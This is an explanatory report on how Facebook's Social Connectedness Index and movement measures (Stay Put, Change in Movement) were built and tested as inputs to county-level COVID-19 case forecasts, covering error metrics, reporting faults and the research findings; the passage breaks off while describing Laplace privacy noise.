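# Facebook movement and friendship data as inputs to county-level COVID-19 case forecasts

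## The task: forecasting weekly new cases in US counties

During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of research groups forecast how many new cases each US county would report over the coming weeks. Some gave their models Facebook data as well as past case counts. Two measures, Stay Put and Change in Movement, described how much people moved around within a county. A third, social proximity to cases, averaged the case rates of other counties, giving more weight to those with closer friendship links to the county being forecast. It was unclear how much these data improved accuracy over using past case counts alone.

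### What the forecasters predicted

The target was incidence, the number of new cases a county reports in a week running from Sunday to Saturday. The counts came from Johns Hopkins University, which collected the running totals that local health departments posted on their websites. Subtracting one Saturday's total from the next Saturday's gives the new cases for the week. In an example from *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a team submitting on Monday, October 12, 2020 would forecast October 11 to 17 as "one week ahead" and October 18 to 24 as "two weeks ahead". Each forecast horizon refers to a single week, so a two-week-ahead forecast is not a total for both weeks.

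Most studies forecast cases one to four weeks ahead. The US has 3,143 counties and county equivalents, and the main Facebook-based models covered the roughly 3,100 in the 48 contiguous states, so one round of forecasts for all four weeks meant more than 12,000 numbers. County populations vary widely. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) sorted counties by population into five groups with equal numbers of counties. Those in the smallest group had fewer than about 9,000 people each, and those in the largest had more than about 93,000, up to around ten million in Los Angeles County.

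Officials wanted county forecasts because they made many of their decisions at that level. White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, report that many of California's local health departments asked for county rather than state forecasts because the epidemic varied so much from place to place. The state's own forecasting tool, which covered hospital patients and deaths, helped inform stay-at-home orders, mask mandates and planning for hospital capacity. Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, list another use, the allocation of ventilators, protective equipment and travel nurses. Infected people are usually counted as cases well before any of them die, so a good case forecast would give officials more time to act than a forecast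 of deaths.

### From contact to case count

An infection takes days to appear in published case counts. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of households and traced contacts and estimates that symptoms appear after an average of 6.5 days for the original virus, 4.6 for the Delta variant and 3.6 for Omicron. The person then has to get a test, a laboratory has to process it, and a health department has to publish the result. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani, 2021) puts the typical lag from first symptoms to published report at five to ten days, with a median of eight in November 2020 and some lags of 30 days or more, though these figures are rough because over half the patient records behind them had no symptom date. Part of that lag comes after the test. For New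 York City in August and September 2020, *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* gives an average of 3.3 days from test to report, with only 4% of cases reported on the day of the test and 87% within five days.

The delays of 6.5 and eight days add up to about two weeks, so an infection from the dinner on the 1st appears in the case count around the 15th. Most of the cases a county will report next week therefore come from infections that have already happened. Cases two weeks out come largely from infections happening about now, and cases three or four weeks out depend on contacts that people have yet to make.

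Movement data looked promising because a daily measure shows within days that people in a county are going out more, while the case count takes a week or two to respond. Cases elsewhere could also give early warning, since an outbreak in a city may appear in the city's own counts before visitors carry the virus to a rural county and someone there tests positive. Both ideas rest on assumptions that Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein (2021) spell out in *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies*. Facebook friends must be more likely than strangers to meet in person, and more movement must mean more contact of the kind that spreads disease. Stay-at-home orders weaken the first assumption, and masks and distancing weaken the second.

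Even if the assumptions hold, there is also good reason to expect such data to add little. Case trends tend to continue, and a county's last few weeks of cases already reflect how much its residents were mixing. If people have been going out more since September, the case curve will have turned upward by October, and a model that extends the curve will pick up the effect without movement data. Movement data then help only when movement changes abruptly, and only until the change shows up in the case counts. Movement may even lag behind cases, if people stay home because they have heard that local cases are rising. Similarly, outbreaks in connected counties provide no new information once the imported infections have entered the local count.

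Lopez and colleagues describe case forecasting as hard because traditional public health data contain no clear signal that moves before cases do. They call the evidence for outside sources unclear, noting that internet searches, medical claims and online surveys had improved case forecasts only modestly. A correlation between movement and later cases is therefore weak evidence that movement data would improve a forecast. The informative test is to run the same model with and without the extra data and compare the errors.

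### The Forecast Hub

Teams submitted many of their forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched in April 2020. They uploaded forecasts every week in a common format, with a time stamp so that nobody could secretly improve a forecast later. The Hub began taking case forecasts in July 2020 and accepted county-level forecasts only for cases. Cramer and colleagues report that it held over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

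A county forecast consisted of seven quantiles, at the 2.5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 97.5 percent levels. If a team's 90 percent quantile for a county was 160 cases, the team thought there was a 90 percent chance that the county would report 160 or fewer. The 50 percent quantile, or median, served as the single best guess.

The Hub's organizers also produced two forecasts that nearly every later study uses for comparison. The persistence baseline uses the latest week's count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks, with a range of uncertainty based on how much counts have changed in the past. The Forecast Hub ensemble takes the median of teams' eligible forecasts separately for each county, horizon and quantile, which limits the effect of any one very inaccurate model. In a typical week, around 30 models contributed case forecasts, though fewer covered every county. The CDC published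 the ensemble's case forecasts from August 2020 until December 2021, when it stopped because they had proved unreliable.

Neither comparison isolates the value of Facebook data. A model can beat persistence just by extending a trend in past cases, and it could beat the ensemble because it has a better algorithm. The ensemble also drew on movement data, since seven of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated used mobility data of some kind.

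### Measuring the error

The usual score is mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between forecast and reported cases, ignoring its sign. With $\hat{y}_i$ as the forecast for county $i$, $y_i$ as the reported count and $N$ as the number of counties,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, which makes large misses count for more:

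$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Percentage error divides the gap between forecast and reported cases by the reported count. It is undefined when a county reports zero cases, as small counties often do, so Lucas and colleagues calculated it only for the 50 most populous counties.

The choice between these matters more than one might expect. Take three invented counties, each with 50 new cases per 10,000 residents, and two rival forecasts:

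| County | Population | Reported cases | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,400 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 500 | 490 | 300 |
| Small | 10,000 | 50 | 45 | 20 |

Forecast A misses by 1,000, 10 and 5 cases, for an MAE of 338. Forecast B misses by 600, 200 and 30, for an MAE of 277. B scores better, although it would have badly misled officials in two of the three counties. The large county accounts for nearly 99% of A's total error, so even perfect forecasts in the other two would barely have lowered its MAE. B also has the lower RMSE, at 366 compared with 577 for A.

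In cases per 10,000 residents, A's errors are 5, 1 and 5, with an average of 3.7. B's are 3, 20 and 30, with an average of 17.7, so A is much more accurate on this measure. Average percentage errors of 7% for A and 35% for B give the same ranking.

The weakness of rates is that chance events in tiny counties can dominate the average. A single case shifts the rate by a whole point in the small county, while the same shift takes 200 cases in the large one. In the forecasts that Vahedi and colleagues made for early November 2020, most of the counties with high errors per 10,000 were in the rural Midwest and had relatively few cases in total. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recommend adding one to each count, to handle zeros, and scoring the logarithm alongside the usual scores. The result behaves roughly like a percentage error.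 On forecasts from the European counterpart of the Hub, this changed which models scored best. They also acknowledge that plain counts have the advantage of emphasizing the places and times with the most cases. A hospital planner for a whole state may reasonably prefer MAE, but the per-capita version is more informative about whether a model works in a typical county. If a study reports only MAE in cases, its results mostly reflect errors in big cities.

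All these measures ignore how confident a forecast was. The weighted interval score (WIS) takes that into account, and it remained in use in 2026, when *EpiFlow* (2026) described it as the de facto standard for scoring epidemic forecasts. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, build it up from prediction intervals. An interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$ gets the score

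$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y-u).$$

The first term penalizes width, and the other two penalize a miss below or above. Suppose a team's 80% interval runs from 100 to 160 cases, so that $\alpha = 0.2$. If the county reports 150, the score is the width, 60. If it reports 180, the miss of 20 cases costs another $10 \times 20 = 200$, for a total of 260. Lower is better. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median $m$:

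$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The seven quantiles of a county forecast form three intervals, at 50, 80 and 95 percent. For a single-number forecast, the weighted interval score (WIS) equals the absolute error, so like the absolute error, it gives most of the weight to counties with many cases.

### Faults in the case counts

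Even a perfect forecast of infections would have scored badly in some weeks, because the reported counts depended on when offices were open as well as on how many people were ill. Fewer cases were reported at weekends, but this has little effect on weekly totals because every week includes one weekend. Holidays are a bigger problem, because they cause swings in the counts that are too abrupt to reflect the epidemic itself. Lucas and colleagues report that the national daily count fell from 240,000 on December 23, 2020 to below 100,000 on December 25, was back at 240,000 on December 31, and dropped by 90,000 the next day.

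The distortion also affected the weekly figures. Vahedi and colleagues note a dip in the week of December 20 to 26 and then, in the week of January 3 to 9, the highest weekly count of the pandemic up to that time, which late reports probably inflated. A persistence forecast would have started too low from the Christmas week and too high from the January peak. Any model that used recent cases as an input had a similar problem. Because both studies' evaluation periods lasted only about four months and included these weeks, the holidays strongly affect their averages.

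When Lucas and colleagues scored their model against a seven-day rolling average instead of the raw counts, its one-week MAE fell from 87 to 63 cases per county. The drop gives a sense of how much of the measured error was reporting noise, but some of the drop occurred because they had trained the model on smoothed counts.

Some counties had no usable data for months. Lucas and colleagues point out that the Johns Hopkins figures show zero cases from April 2020 through July 2021 in 23 Utah counties, including Cache, Washington and Weber, each with more than 100,000 people. Every county in Nebraska shows zero for June and July 2021. Lucas and colleagues dropped any training example that contained a week with zero new cases. If such counties stay in an evaluation, persistence gets them exactly right by forecasting zero, while a model that infers infections there from movement or from connected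 counties is scored as wrong. False zeros also lower any average of case rates that includes those counties, such as social proximity to cases.

Health departments also revised their figures and sometimes uploaded a large backlog in one day. A correction could make a count negative, as in Missouri in April 2021. Lopez and colleagues found later revisions in 17% of the state-level weeks they checked. A researcher who tests a model on the corrected numbers therefore gives it information that no forecaster had at the time.

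### Three types of model

Many of the Hub's teams used compartmental models, which divide a population into groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered and calculate the flow between them. Most of the work with Facebook data instead used models that learned patterns directly from past numbers.

The simplest such method is the autoregressive model, which predicts a quantity from its own earlier values. For weekly cases $y_t$ it might take the form

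$$y_{t+1} = a + b_1 y_t + b_2 y_{t-1} + b_3 y_{t-2},$$

with the coefficients chosen to fit past data. Adding a movement measure means adding one more term with its own coefficient.

Gradient-boosted trees replace the straight-line formula with many small decision trees. One tree might split counties by whether last week's rate exceeded 30 per 10,000, then by whether movement had risen, and assign a number to each resulting group. Each later tree fits the remaining errors, and the forecast is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. This lets the effect of movement differ between counties with many cases and those with few, without the researcher specifying how.

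A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences. It processes the weeks in order and carries a store of numbers from each week to the next. Three "gates", learned in training, control what the network adds to the store, removes from it and outputs. An LSTM can in principle learn patterns that depend on the order of events, such as a rise in movement followed by a rise in cases two weeks later. But it has many more parameters than an autoregressive model, and in early 2021 there was less than a year of weekly data to fit them.

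## 2018 to 2020: from friendship links to social proximity to cases

In 2018, two years before the pandemic, economists working with Facebook published the map of friendships between counties that is used to calculate social proximity to cases (SPC). The map barely changes from year to year, so the week-to-week changes in SPC come from the case rates.

### The Social Connectedness Index

The weights come from the Social Connectedness Index (SCI). Bailey, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *Social Connectedness* (2018) for 3,136 US counties, using all friendship links between people who had been active on Facebook in the 30 days before a snapshot in April 2016. Facebook assigned each user to a county using the city in their profile and information from their device and internet connection. Every link counted equally, whether it was with a sibling or a coworker from ten years earlier.

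That first index was simply a scaled count of links, with a maximum of 1,000,000 for friendships within Los Angeles County. Counts depend heavily on size, since two large counties will share many friendships even if their residents have no special connection. Bailey and colleagues therefore also divided the count by the product of the two counties' numbers of Facebook users, and called the result the "relative probability of friendship". In later releases this ratio became the index itself:

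$$\text{SCI}_{ij} = \frac{\text{Friendships}_{ij}}{\text{Users}_i \times \text{Users}_j}.$$

The denominator is the number of possible friendships between counties $i$ and $j$. If one county has 20,000 users and the other has 50,000, there are a billion possible pairs, and 100,000 actual friendships would give a ratio of 1 in 10,000.

The public file contains scaled values instead of these tiny fractions. According to Meta's *Social Connectedness Index Methodology*, the company divides each ratio by the largest one in the file, multiplies by 1,000,000,000 and rounds to a whole number, with a minimum of 1. The values are meaningful only in comparison with each other. If a county has an SCI of 3,000 with county A and 1,000 with county B, its users are three times as likely to be friends with a given user in A as with a given user in B.

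Facebook friendships are a reasonable record of who knows whom, because both people have to agree to the link and most users add people they have met in real life. Bailey and colleagues cite a September 2014 survey in which 58% of US adults used Facebook. Among online adults, usage was similar across income, education and racial groups, but it fell from 87% of those aged 18 to 29 to 56% of those over 65. The data therefore underrepresent the friendships of older people, who were at highest risk from COVID-19.

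In the average county, weighted by population, 55% of Facebook friends live within 50 miles, where only 1.3% of the US population lives. When Bailey and colleagues modeled the number of links between pairs of counties, a 10% increase in distance was associated with about 15% fewer links. Their estimates also imply that two counties in the same state have about four and a half times as many links as two counties the same distance apart in different states.

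Distance explains only part of the pattern of friendships. San Francisco County and Kern County, California, both have slightly under a million people, but 57% of Kern residents' friends live within 50 miles, compared with 27% for San Francisco. Kern also has unusually strong ties to Oklahoma and Arkansas, probably because families moved there to escape the Dust Bowl in the 1930s. Long-distance ties like these are the main reason for forecasters to use friendship data, since a map already shows which counties are neighbors.

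Kern's ties to Oklahoma also suggest why the index changes slowly. People keep old friends on Facebook after they move, and each year they add few new ones compared with those they already have. Johnston, Kuchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Connectedness Index*, found a correlation of 0.97 between the US county values in the 2021 and January 2026 releases. Researchers could therefore use a single snapshot from March 2020 for the whole first year of the pandemic.

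The index could not reflect the effect of a stay-at-home order, because friendship links stayed the same when a family canceled a visit to relatives in another state. Comparing releases would not solve this, even over longer periods. Facebook advises against treating them as a time series because it has changed how it calculates the index.

### Privacy protection

The public file has one number for each pair of areas and no information about individual friendships. For the August 2020 release, Meta left out areas with fewer than 100 active users. It also adjusted each count of friendships by adding a random number drawn from a normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and rounded to a whole number. The published index was the average of ten versions, each calculated from a random sample of 99% of users.

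Noise of that size hides roughly one friendship. Someone with 60 friends in another county would change the count by 60, so their privacy depended mainly on the size of the group around them. Meta's account of the 2020 release does not state epsilon, the differential privacy parameter that limits how much one person's data can change the published figures.

Johnston and colleagues describe stricter rules for the 2026 release. Areas need at least 500 users, and only people with more than 20 friends count. Meta adds noise to the numbers of users as well as the numbers of friendships before it calculates the ratio. The amount of noise follows a standard called Gaussian differential privacy. Roughly, this makes working out from the published figures whether one person was in the data at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centers are a set distance apart. A smaller distance means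 stronger protection.

For forecasting, the noise matters mostly in small counties. One friendship between two counties with 2,000 users each gives the same ratio as 10,000 friendships between two counties with 200,000 users each. A single unit of noise can therefore look like a substantial tie between two rural counties, but it makes no visible difference between two cities. Because Meta did not let the noisy counts fall below zero, noise could only raise the count for pairs with no friendships.

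### Westchester and Lodi

In *The Geographic Spread of COVID-19 Correlates with the Structure of Social Networks* (2020), Kuchler, Russel and Stroebel tested whether friendships could have shown where the virus would spread. They released the study in April and expanded it in August and again in December, by which time its title was *The geographic spread of COVID-19 correlates with structure of social networks* (2020). The three had a research consulting relationship with Facebook, but they state that nobody at the company reviewed the paper.

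Kuchler and colleagues began with two early hotspots. One was Westchester County, just north of New York City, which includes New Rochelle, the site of the first major outbreak in the eastern US. The other was Lodi, a province of about 230,000 people in northern Italy, where doctors detected the country's earliest cases. For each hotspot, they compared other areas' friendship ties to it with those areas' reported cases per 10,000 residents at the end of March 2020.

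Across the US, the pattern of Facebook ties to Westchester often matched the pattern of cases. The Florida coast and Colorado's ski resorts had strong ties to Westchester and many cases, while western Pennsylvania and West Virginia were much closer but had weaker ties and fewer cases. News reports at the time described wealthy New Yorkers leaving for their second homes. Kuchler and colleagues also cite Coven and Gupta, who found that people fleeing New York City were more likely to go to counties with stronger Facebook ties to it. Seattle was an exception, with few ties to Westchester but many cases, because it had its own early outbreak.

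To measure the match, they left out counties within 50 miles of Westchester, whose residents might meet people from Westchester in shops or churches without being friends with them. Among the remaining counties, a doubling of the SCI with Westchester was associated with 0.88 more cases per 10,000 residents. The figure fell slightly, to 0.80, when they controlled for income, population density, how urban the county was and its distance from Westchester. For distance, they sorted the counties into 100 bands, so in effect they compared counties about equally far away.

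Ties to Westchester explained only a small part of the variation in case rates between counties. The full model, including the controls, had an R-squared of 0.190, meaning that it accounted for 19% of that variation. The ties contributed 0.037 of the 0.190 beyond the other variables. Kuchler and colleagues report a somewhat larger contribution of 0.057 for ties to Lodi, but Italy has only about a hundred provinces, so a few of them can change the result a lot.

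They also ran placebo regressions, replacing ties to the hotspot with ties to other counties. Places with many outside friendships tend to have more visitors from everywhere, and perhaps more testing. If ties to a county without an outbreak predicted cases equally well, the Westchester result would be weak evidence of spread from New York. Still, a placebo cannot rule out every other explanation. Doctors in a resort town full of New Yorkers may have tested more people because they knew where their patients had come from, so the town would report more cases even with the same number of infections.

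The hotspot study also had an advantage that no forecaster has, since it picked Westchester and Lodi after both had become known as centers of the outbreak. By the summer of 2020 the virus was spreading from many places at once, so a forecaster needed a measure that covered every county and changed as the outbreaks moved.

### How to calculate social proximity to cases

SPC does this by averaging the case rates of all connected counties, with the SCI as the weight. With $c_{j,t}$ as the number of new cases per 10,000 residents of county $j$ in period $t$, the SPC of county $i$ is

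$$\text{SPC}_{i,t} = \sum_{j} \frac{\text{SCI}_{ij}}{\sum_{k}\text{SCI}_{ik}}\, c_{j,t}.$$

The fraction is county $j$'s share of all of county $i$'s ties. The shares add up to one, so SPC is itself a case rate. Meta's scaling to 1,000,000,000 cancels out.

Suppose a county has ties to just two others. One has an SCI of 3,000 with it and 40 new cases per 10,000 residents, and the other has an SCI of 1,000 and 8 new cases per 10,000. The first gets three quarters of the weight, so

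$$\text{SPC} = \frac{3{,}000 \times 40 + 1{,}000 \times 8}{3{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 32.$$

If the first county's rate falls to 20 the next week, SPC falls to 17, even though nothing has changed in the county itself.

This formula takes no account of how many people live in the connected counties. Suppose the first has 50,000 residents and the second has 1,000,000. The SCI measures the chance of a friendship with any one person, so the number of friends in a county depends on the SCI times its population. (Strictly, it should be the number of Facebook users, but Meta does not publish that.) With these products as weights, the result is

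$$\frac{3{,}000 \times 50{,}000 \times 40 + 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 8}{3{,}000 \times 50{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 12.$$

About 87% of the friends live in the large county, where the case rate is low, but the published formula gives that county only a quarter of the weight. The second calculation is more accurate if the goal is to measure how many infected friends people might meet. Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021), in *Interdependent program evaluation*, also weighted each county by its share of friendships in a study of lockdowns.

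The published weighting also depends on where county lines run. If the large county were split into ten counties of 100,000 people, each with the same SCI of 1,000 and the same 8 cases per 10,000, SPC would drop from 32 to about 15, while the population-weighted figure would stay at 12. This matters in the US, where some states have many small counties and others have a few large ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the sum should include the county itself. Kuchler and colleagues sum over all counties, including county $i$, whereas *Spatial networks and the spread of COVID-19* (Flückiger and Ludwig, 2023) applies the same approach to Germany but leaves out the home district. Two people are far more likely to be friends if they live in the same county, so the choice can matter a lot. If the county in the example has an SCI of 20,000 with itself and 10 cases per 10,000, including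 it lowers SPC from 32 to about 14.

If SPC includes the county itself, it partly repeats the county's own recent cases. It can then predict future cases simply because case trends tend to continue, unless the model also has those past cases as a separate input. Leaving the county out makes it easier to see what friendships with other places add.

One variant, the gradient-boosted model of Vahedi and colleagues, averages the logarithms of the case rates, which limits the effect of a few counties with extreme outbreaks. Later researchers applied the same friendship weights to hospital admissions.

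### Did SPC predict later cases?

Kuchler and colleagues tested the measure on US counties from March to November 2020. They divided the time into two-week periods and estimated how growth in SPC in one period related to growth in a county's cases in the next. Because they used logarithms on both sides, the coefficient of 0.321 describes proportional changes. If $C$ stands for the cases that the model expects, then with everything else equal

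$$C_{\text{after doubling}} = 2^{0.321} \times C \approx 1.249\,C,$$

or 24.9% more cases. A county that would otherwise expect 40 new cases per 10,000 over the two weeks would expect 50 if its SPC had been twice as high. A 10% rise in SPC goes with about 3% more cases.

Since most friends live nearby, SPC might have reflected nearby outbreaks. Kuchler and colleagues therefore included a second measure, physical proximity to cases, which weights other counties' cases by distance instead of friendship. They obtained the 24.9% figure after controlling for this measure and for demographic differences. In the August version, whose data ended on July 20, the figure was 22.5%, and the relationship was positive in every two-week period. Adding four more months of data, including the start of the fall wave, changed the result very little.

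How well this separates friendship from nearness depends on the distance measure. Two towns 40 miles apart may share a highway or have a mountain range between them, and Bailey and colleagues found that large rivers and mountains reduce friendships. If distance in miles is a poor measure of how easily people can travel between places, the estimated effect of SPC will include some of the effect of local travel.

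Kuchler and colleagues also tried SPC in a random forest, a method that fits many decision trees to random samples of the data and averages their predictions. They predicted cases in periods not used in training, once with SPC and once without. The model without SPC still included the distance-based measure and the demographic data. In the final period, the error was 0.667 without SPC and 0.652 with it, a reduction of about 2%.

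The 24.9% figure measures how much cases differ between counties with high and low SPC. The 2% figure is more relevant to forecasting, because it measures how much adding SPC to a model that already has the other inputs reduces forecast error. This reduction is small partly because counties with high SPC are often close to other outbreaks, so a model without SPC already predicts many cases there. Much of the remaining error comes from things that friendship ties cannot capture, such as an outbreak in a prison or a backlog of test results.

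### Phone locations and symptom searches

By late 2020 forecasters could also use the Location Exposure Index (LEX), which economists had built from smartphone locations. For each pair of counties, it gives the share of phones seen in one county on a given day that had been in the other at some point in the previous two weeks. Forecasters can weight case rates by these shares, as SPC does with friendships. Google also published data on how often people in an area searched for symptoms of illness.

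Kuchler and colleagues compared SPC with phone-location data and search data. In counties that had both, adding SPC improved the predictions little. But neither source covered every county, while the SCI covered nearly all of them, so part of SPC's advantage was that it was available where the others were not.

The SCI has practical advantages over phone location data. Forecasters need a continuing supply of location data, and companies tend to leave out small counties where few people carry the relevant apps. The SCI is free, and a forecaster needs to download it only once. But the comparison also suggests that SPC was mostly a proxy for travel, and that a forecaster who could observe travel directly had little need for friendship data.

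The German study by Flückiger and Ludwig supports the opposite conclusion. They used weekly case rates in 401 districts from January to May 2020 and compared weights based on trips recorded by phones in 2019, commuting and the SCI. Each model also included the district's own case rate in the previous week. With phone-trip weights, in the weeks before Germany closed schools and many shops in mid-March, an increase of one case per 10,000 in the weighted average of other districts was associated with 0.82 more cases per 10,000 in the home district a week later. The figure was 0.85 with commuting weights and 1.74 with friendship weights. When they included several networks in one model, the friendship figure stayed about the same while the others shrank.

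Flückiger and Ludwig suggest that friends have closer contact than commuters or people passing through, which would make each meeting riskier. This is plausible, but the larger coefficient for friendship may partly come from how they built the averages. They based their phone and commuting weights on numbers of people, so most of the weight went to a few nearby or populous districts. Their friendship weights used the SCI without population and were spread much more evenly. An average over many districts varies less from place to place, so the same difference in cases produces a larger coefficient.

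The overall fit better indicates the value for forecasting. The R-squared was 0.827 with only the district's own past cases and the control variables, and adding any one of the three networks raised it to 0.831. A statistical criterion that penalizes extra complexity favored the friendship version, but the differences in fit between the networks were tiny. The friendship and phone-trip weights also had a correlation of 0.86, so neither could contain much information that the other lacked.

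### What friendships stand for

Prusaczyk, Pietka and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Facebook's Social Connectedness Index in Modeling COVID-19 Spread*, looked at whether Missouri counties with more friendships between them had similar epidemics. For each of the 6,555 pairs of counties, they calculated the correlation between the two counties' daily new cases from March 8 to September 30, 2020. They counted a pair as linked if the correlation was at least 0.60, which was true of 1,114 pairs, or 17%.

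They then used an exponential random graph model, which estimates the odds of a link between two places while allowing for links' tendency to cluster. If county A's cases move with B's and B's move with C's, A's will probably move with C's too, and an ordinary regression would treat these as three independent pieces of evidence. The model also controlled for population, how rural the counties were and the distance between them. An increase of one in the logarithm of the SCI, which is about a 2.7-fold increase in the SCI if they used natural logarithms, raised the odds of a link by 17%. For a typical pair of counties, that would raise the probability of a link from 17% to about 19%.

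Like Kuchler and colleagues, Prusaczyk and colleagues found that friendships contained some information beyond distance and population. Their result is much weaker evidence for forecasting, though, because they compared cases on the same days and did not show that a rise in one county came before a rise in the other. Daily counts can also move together for reasons unrelated to infection, for example because two health departments both publish few results on Sundays.

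Prusaczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for the link. One is travel, since people often make friends where they work or go to church, and in rural areas that may be a county or two away. The other is that friends tend to share beliefs. Residents of two closely connected counties may be equally willing to wear masks or avoid crowds, so the virus may spread at a similar pace in both even if nobody travels between them. The study could not separate the two explanations. Including demographic characteristics might have helped, but the model failed to converge with them.

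The usefulness of friendship data to a forecaster depends on which explanation is right. If friendships reflect travel, cases in a connected county can give early warning. If they reflect similar populations, cases may rise in both counties in the same week, so neither county's cases would give warning of the other's. Similarity could still help a little if one county reports faster, or if its larger population makes its trend less noisy. If friendships mostly reflect nearness, a forecaster can replace them with distances from a map.

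The evidence favors a mixture of explanations, with travel a large part. The Florida and Colorado cases in March 2020 are hard to explain by nearness, and there is independent evidence that people went from New York to places where they had friends. If SPC adds little once phone-location data are available, that also points to travel. But March 2020 was unusual because there were a few large outbreaks and the virus had not yet reached many counties. Once it was circulating everywhere, visitors contributed less to any county's outbreak.

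The effect of a friendship tie also changed over time. In Flückiger and Ludwig's results, the estimate for friendship-weighted cases fell from 1.74 to 0.37 after the restrictions of mid-March. Reduced travel seems to explain little of this change. Trips between districts fell to about half their earlier level, but when Flückiger and Ludwig repeated the phone-based analysis with each week's actual trips, they found nearly the same drop as with the 2019 trips. They conclude that people were probably behaving differently when they met, for example by keeping their distance. A model fitted to data from before such a change would overestimate the importance of SPC afterward.

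Friends spread news and habits as well as infections. Flückiger and Ludwig warn that awareness of the disease may have spread through the same networks, leading more people in connected districts to get tested. SPC would then predict reported cases better than it predicts infections. This isn't a problem for forecasting reported cases, but it matters for understanding the epidemic.

Friends elsewhere can also affect how much people move around. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a US state's own closure orders reduced its residents' mobility by 3 to 4%, while closures in all the other states, weighted by friendship ties, reduced it by a further 8 to 14%. If people stay home because friends elsewhere are under lockdown, a severe outbreak in a connected county could bring some infections and prevent others. SPC would rise either way, so a single coefficient such as 0.321 can capture only the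 net effect.

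## Spring 2020: how Stay Put and Change in Movement were built and protected

Friendship links barely changed during the pandemic, but daily movements did, and Facebook could observe them through the phones of users who shared their location. Its Data for Good program, which supplies data to researchers and aid organizations, gave new mobility data to partner groups on April 6, 2020. On June 2 the company announced a public file called Movement Range Maps, with daily county figures for Stay Put and Change in Movement. The announcement, *Protecting privacy in Facebook mobility data during the COVID-19 response* (Herdağdelen, Dow and colleagues, 2020), explains how Facebook calculated both figures and protected users' privacy.

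### From phone locations to county figures

The data came from people who used Facebook on a phone and had opted in to Location History and background location collection, which lets an app record a phone's location even when closed. Facebook left out anyone whose phone reported its location during too little of the day. It assigned everyone else to the county where they spent their evenings, so commuters counted toward their home county. The file omitted counties with fewer than 300 qualifying people. Each "day" ran from 8 p.m. to 7:59 p.m. the next evening, local time.

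Facebook measured movement by counting how many different square tiles of Microsoft's Bing map each person's phone appeared in during the day. The tiles are about 600 meters wide at the equator and get smaller toward the poles because of how the map flattens the globe. At the latitude of Philadelphia or Denver, they are about 470 meters wide.

Stay Put is the share of people seen in only one tile. With $U$ as the set of qualifying users in a county on a given day, $|U|$ as their number and $\text{tiles}(u)$ as the number of tiles that user $u$ visited,

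$$\text{Stay Put} = \frac{\text{number of users with } \text{tiles}(u) = 1}{|U|}.$$

Change in Movement starts from the average number of tiles per person, with anyone who visited more than 200 counted as 200:

$$T = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \min(\text{tiles}(u),\, 200).$$

Facebook then compared this average with a baseline $B$ for the same weekday:

$$\text{Change in Movement} = \frac{T - B}{B}.$$

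For US counties, $B$ is the mean of the daily averages for that weekday between February 2 and February 29, 2020. Facebook excluded February 17, Presidents' Day, because people's movement was unusual that day. Each baseline therefore uses four days, except Monday's, which uses three.

Take an invented county with 2,000 qualifying users on Tuesday, April 14, 2020. Together they visited 18,000 tiles, and 700 of them stayed in a single tile. On the four Tuesdays in February, the county's users had averaged 14.6, 15.2, 15.3 and 14.9 tiles, for a baseline of 15. Before any privacy protection, the results are

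$$T = \frac{18{,}000}{2{,}000} = 9, \qquad \text{Change in Movement} = \frac{9-15}{15} = -0.40, \qquad \text{Stay Put} = \frac{700}{2{,}000} = 0.35.$$

People moved around 40% less than in February, and 35% of them stayed near home.

The two measures often change together, but one can change while the other barely does. If office workers stop commuting but still drive to the supermarket, the average number of tiles drops sharply while Stay Put hardly changes. If people who used to walk to a shop two streets away have their groceries delivered instead, Stay Put rises and the average hardly changes.

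Stay Put has no baseline, so it reflects permanent differences between counties as well as the effects of the pandemic. A farmer on a large property may appear in several tiles without meeting anyone, and someone who lives near the edge of a tile may appear in two without going out. Change in Movement removes most of these differences by comparing each county with its own baseline. But that baseline is a winter month, and people in cold places normally move around more in summer. A reading of zero in a Minnesota county in July could mean that people there were still moving much less than in a normal July.

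According to the data dictionary for *Movement Range Data*, the file identified each US county by its federal FIPS code. The published case counts used the same codes, so forecasters could easily match movement to cases.

### Laplace noise

The published figures differed slightly from those in the example because Facebook added random noise. It drew the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around a sharp peak at zero. A Laplace distribution with scale $b$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,b$.

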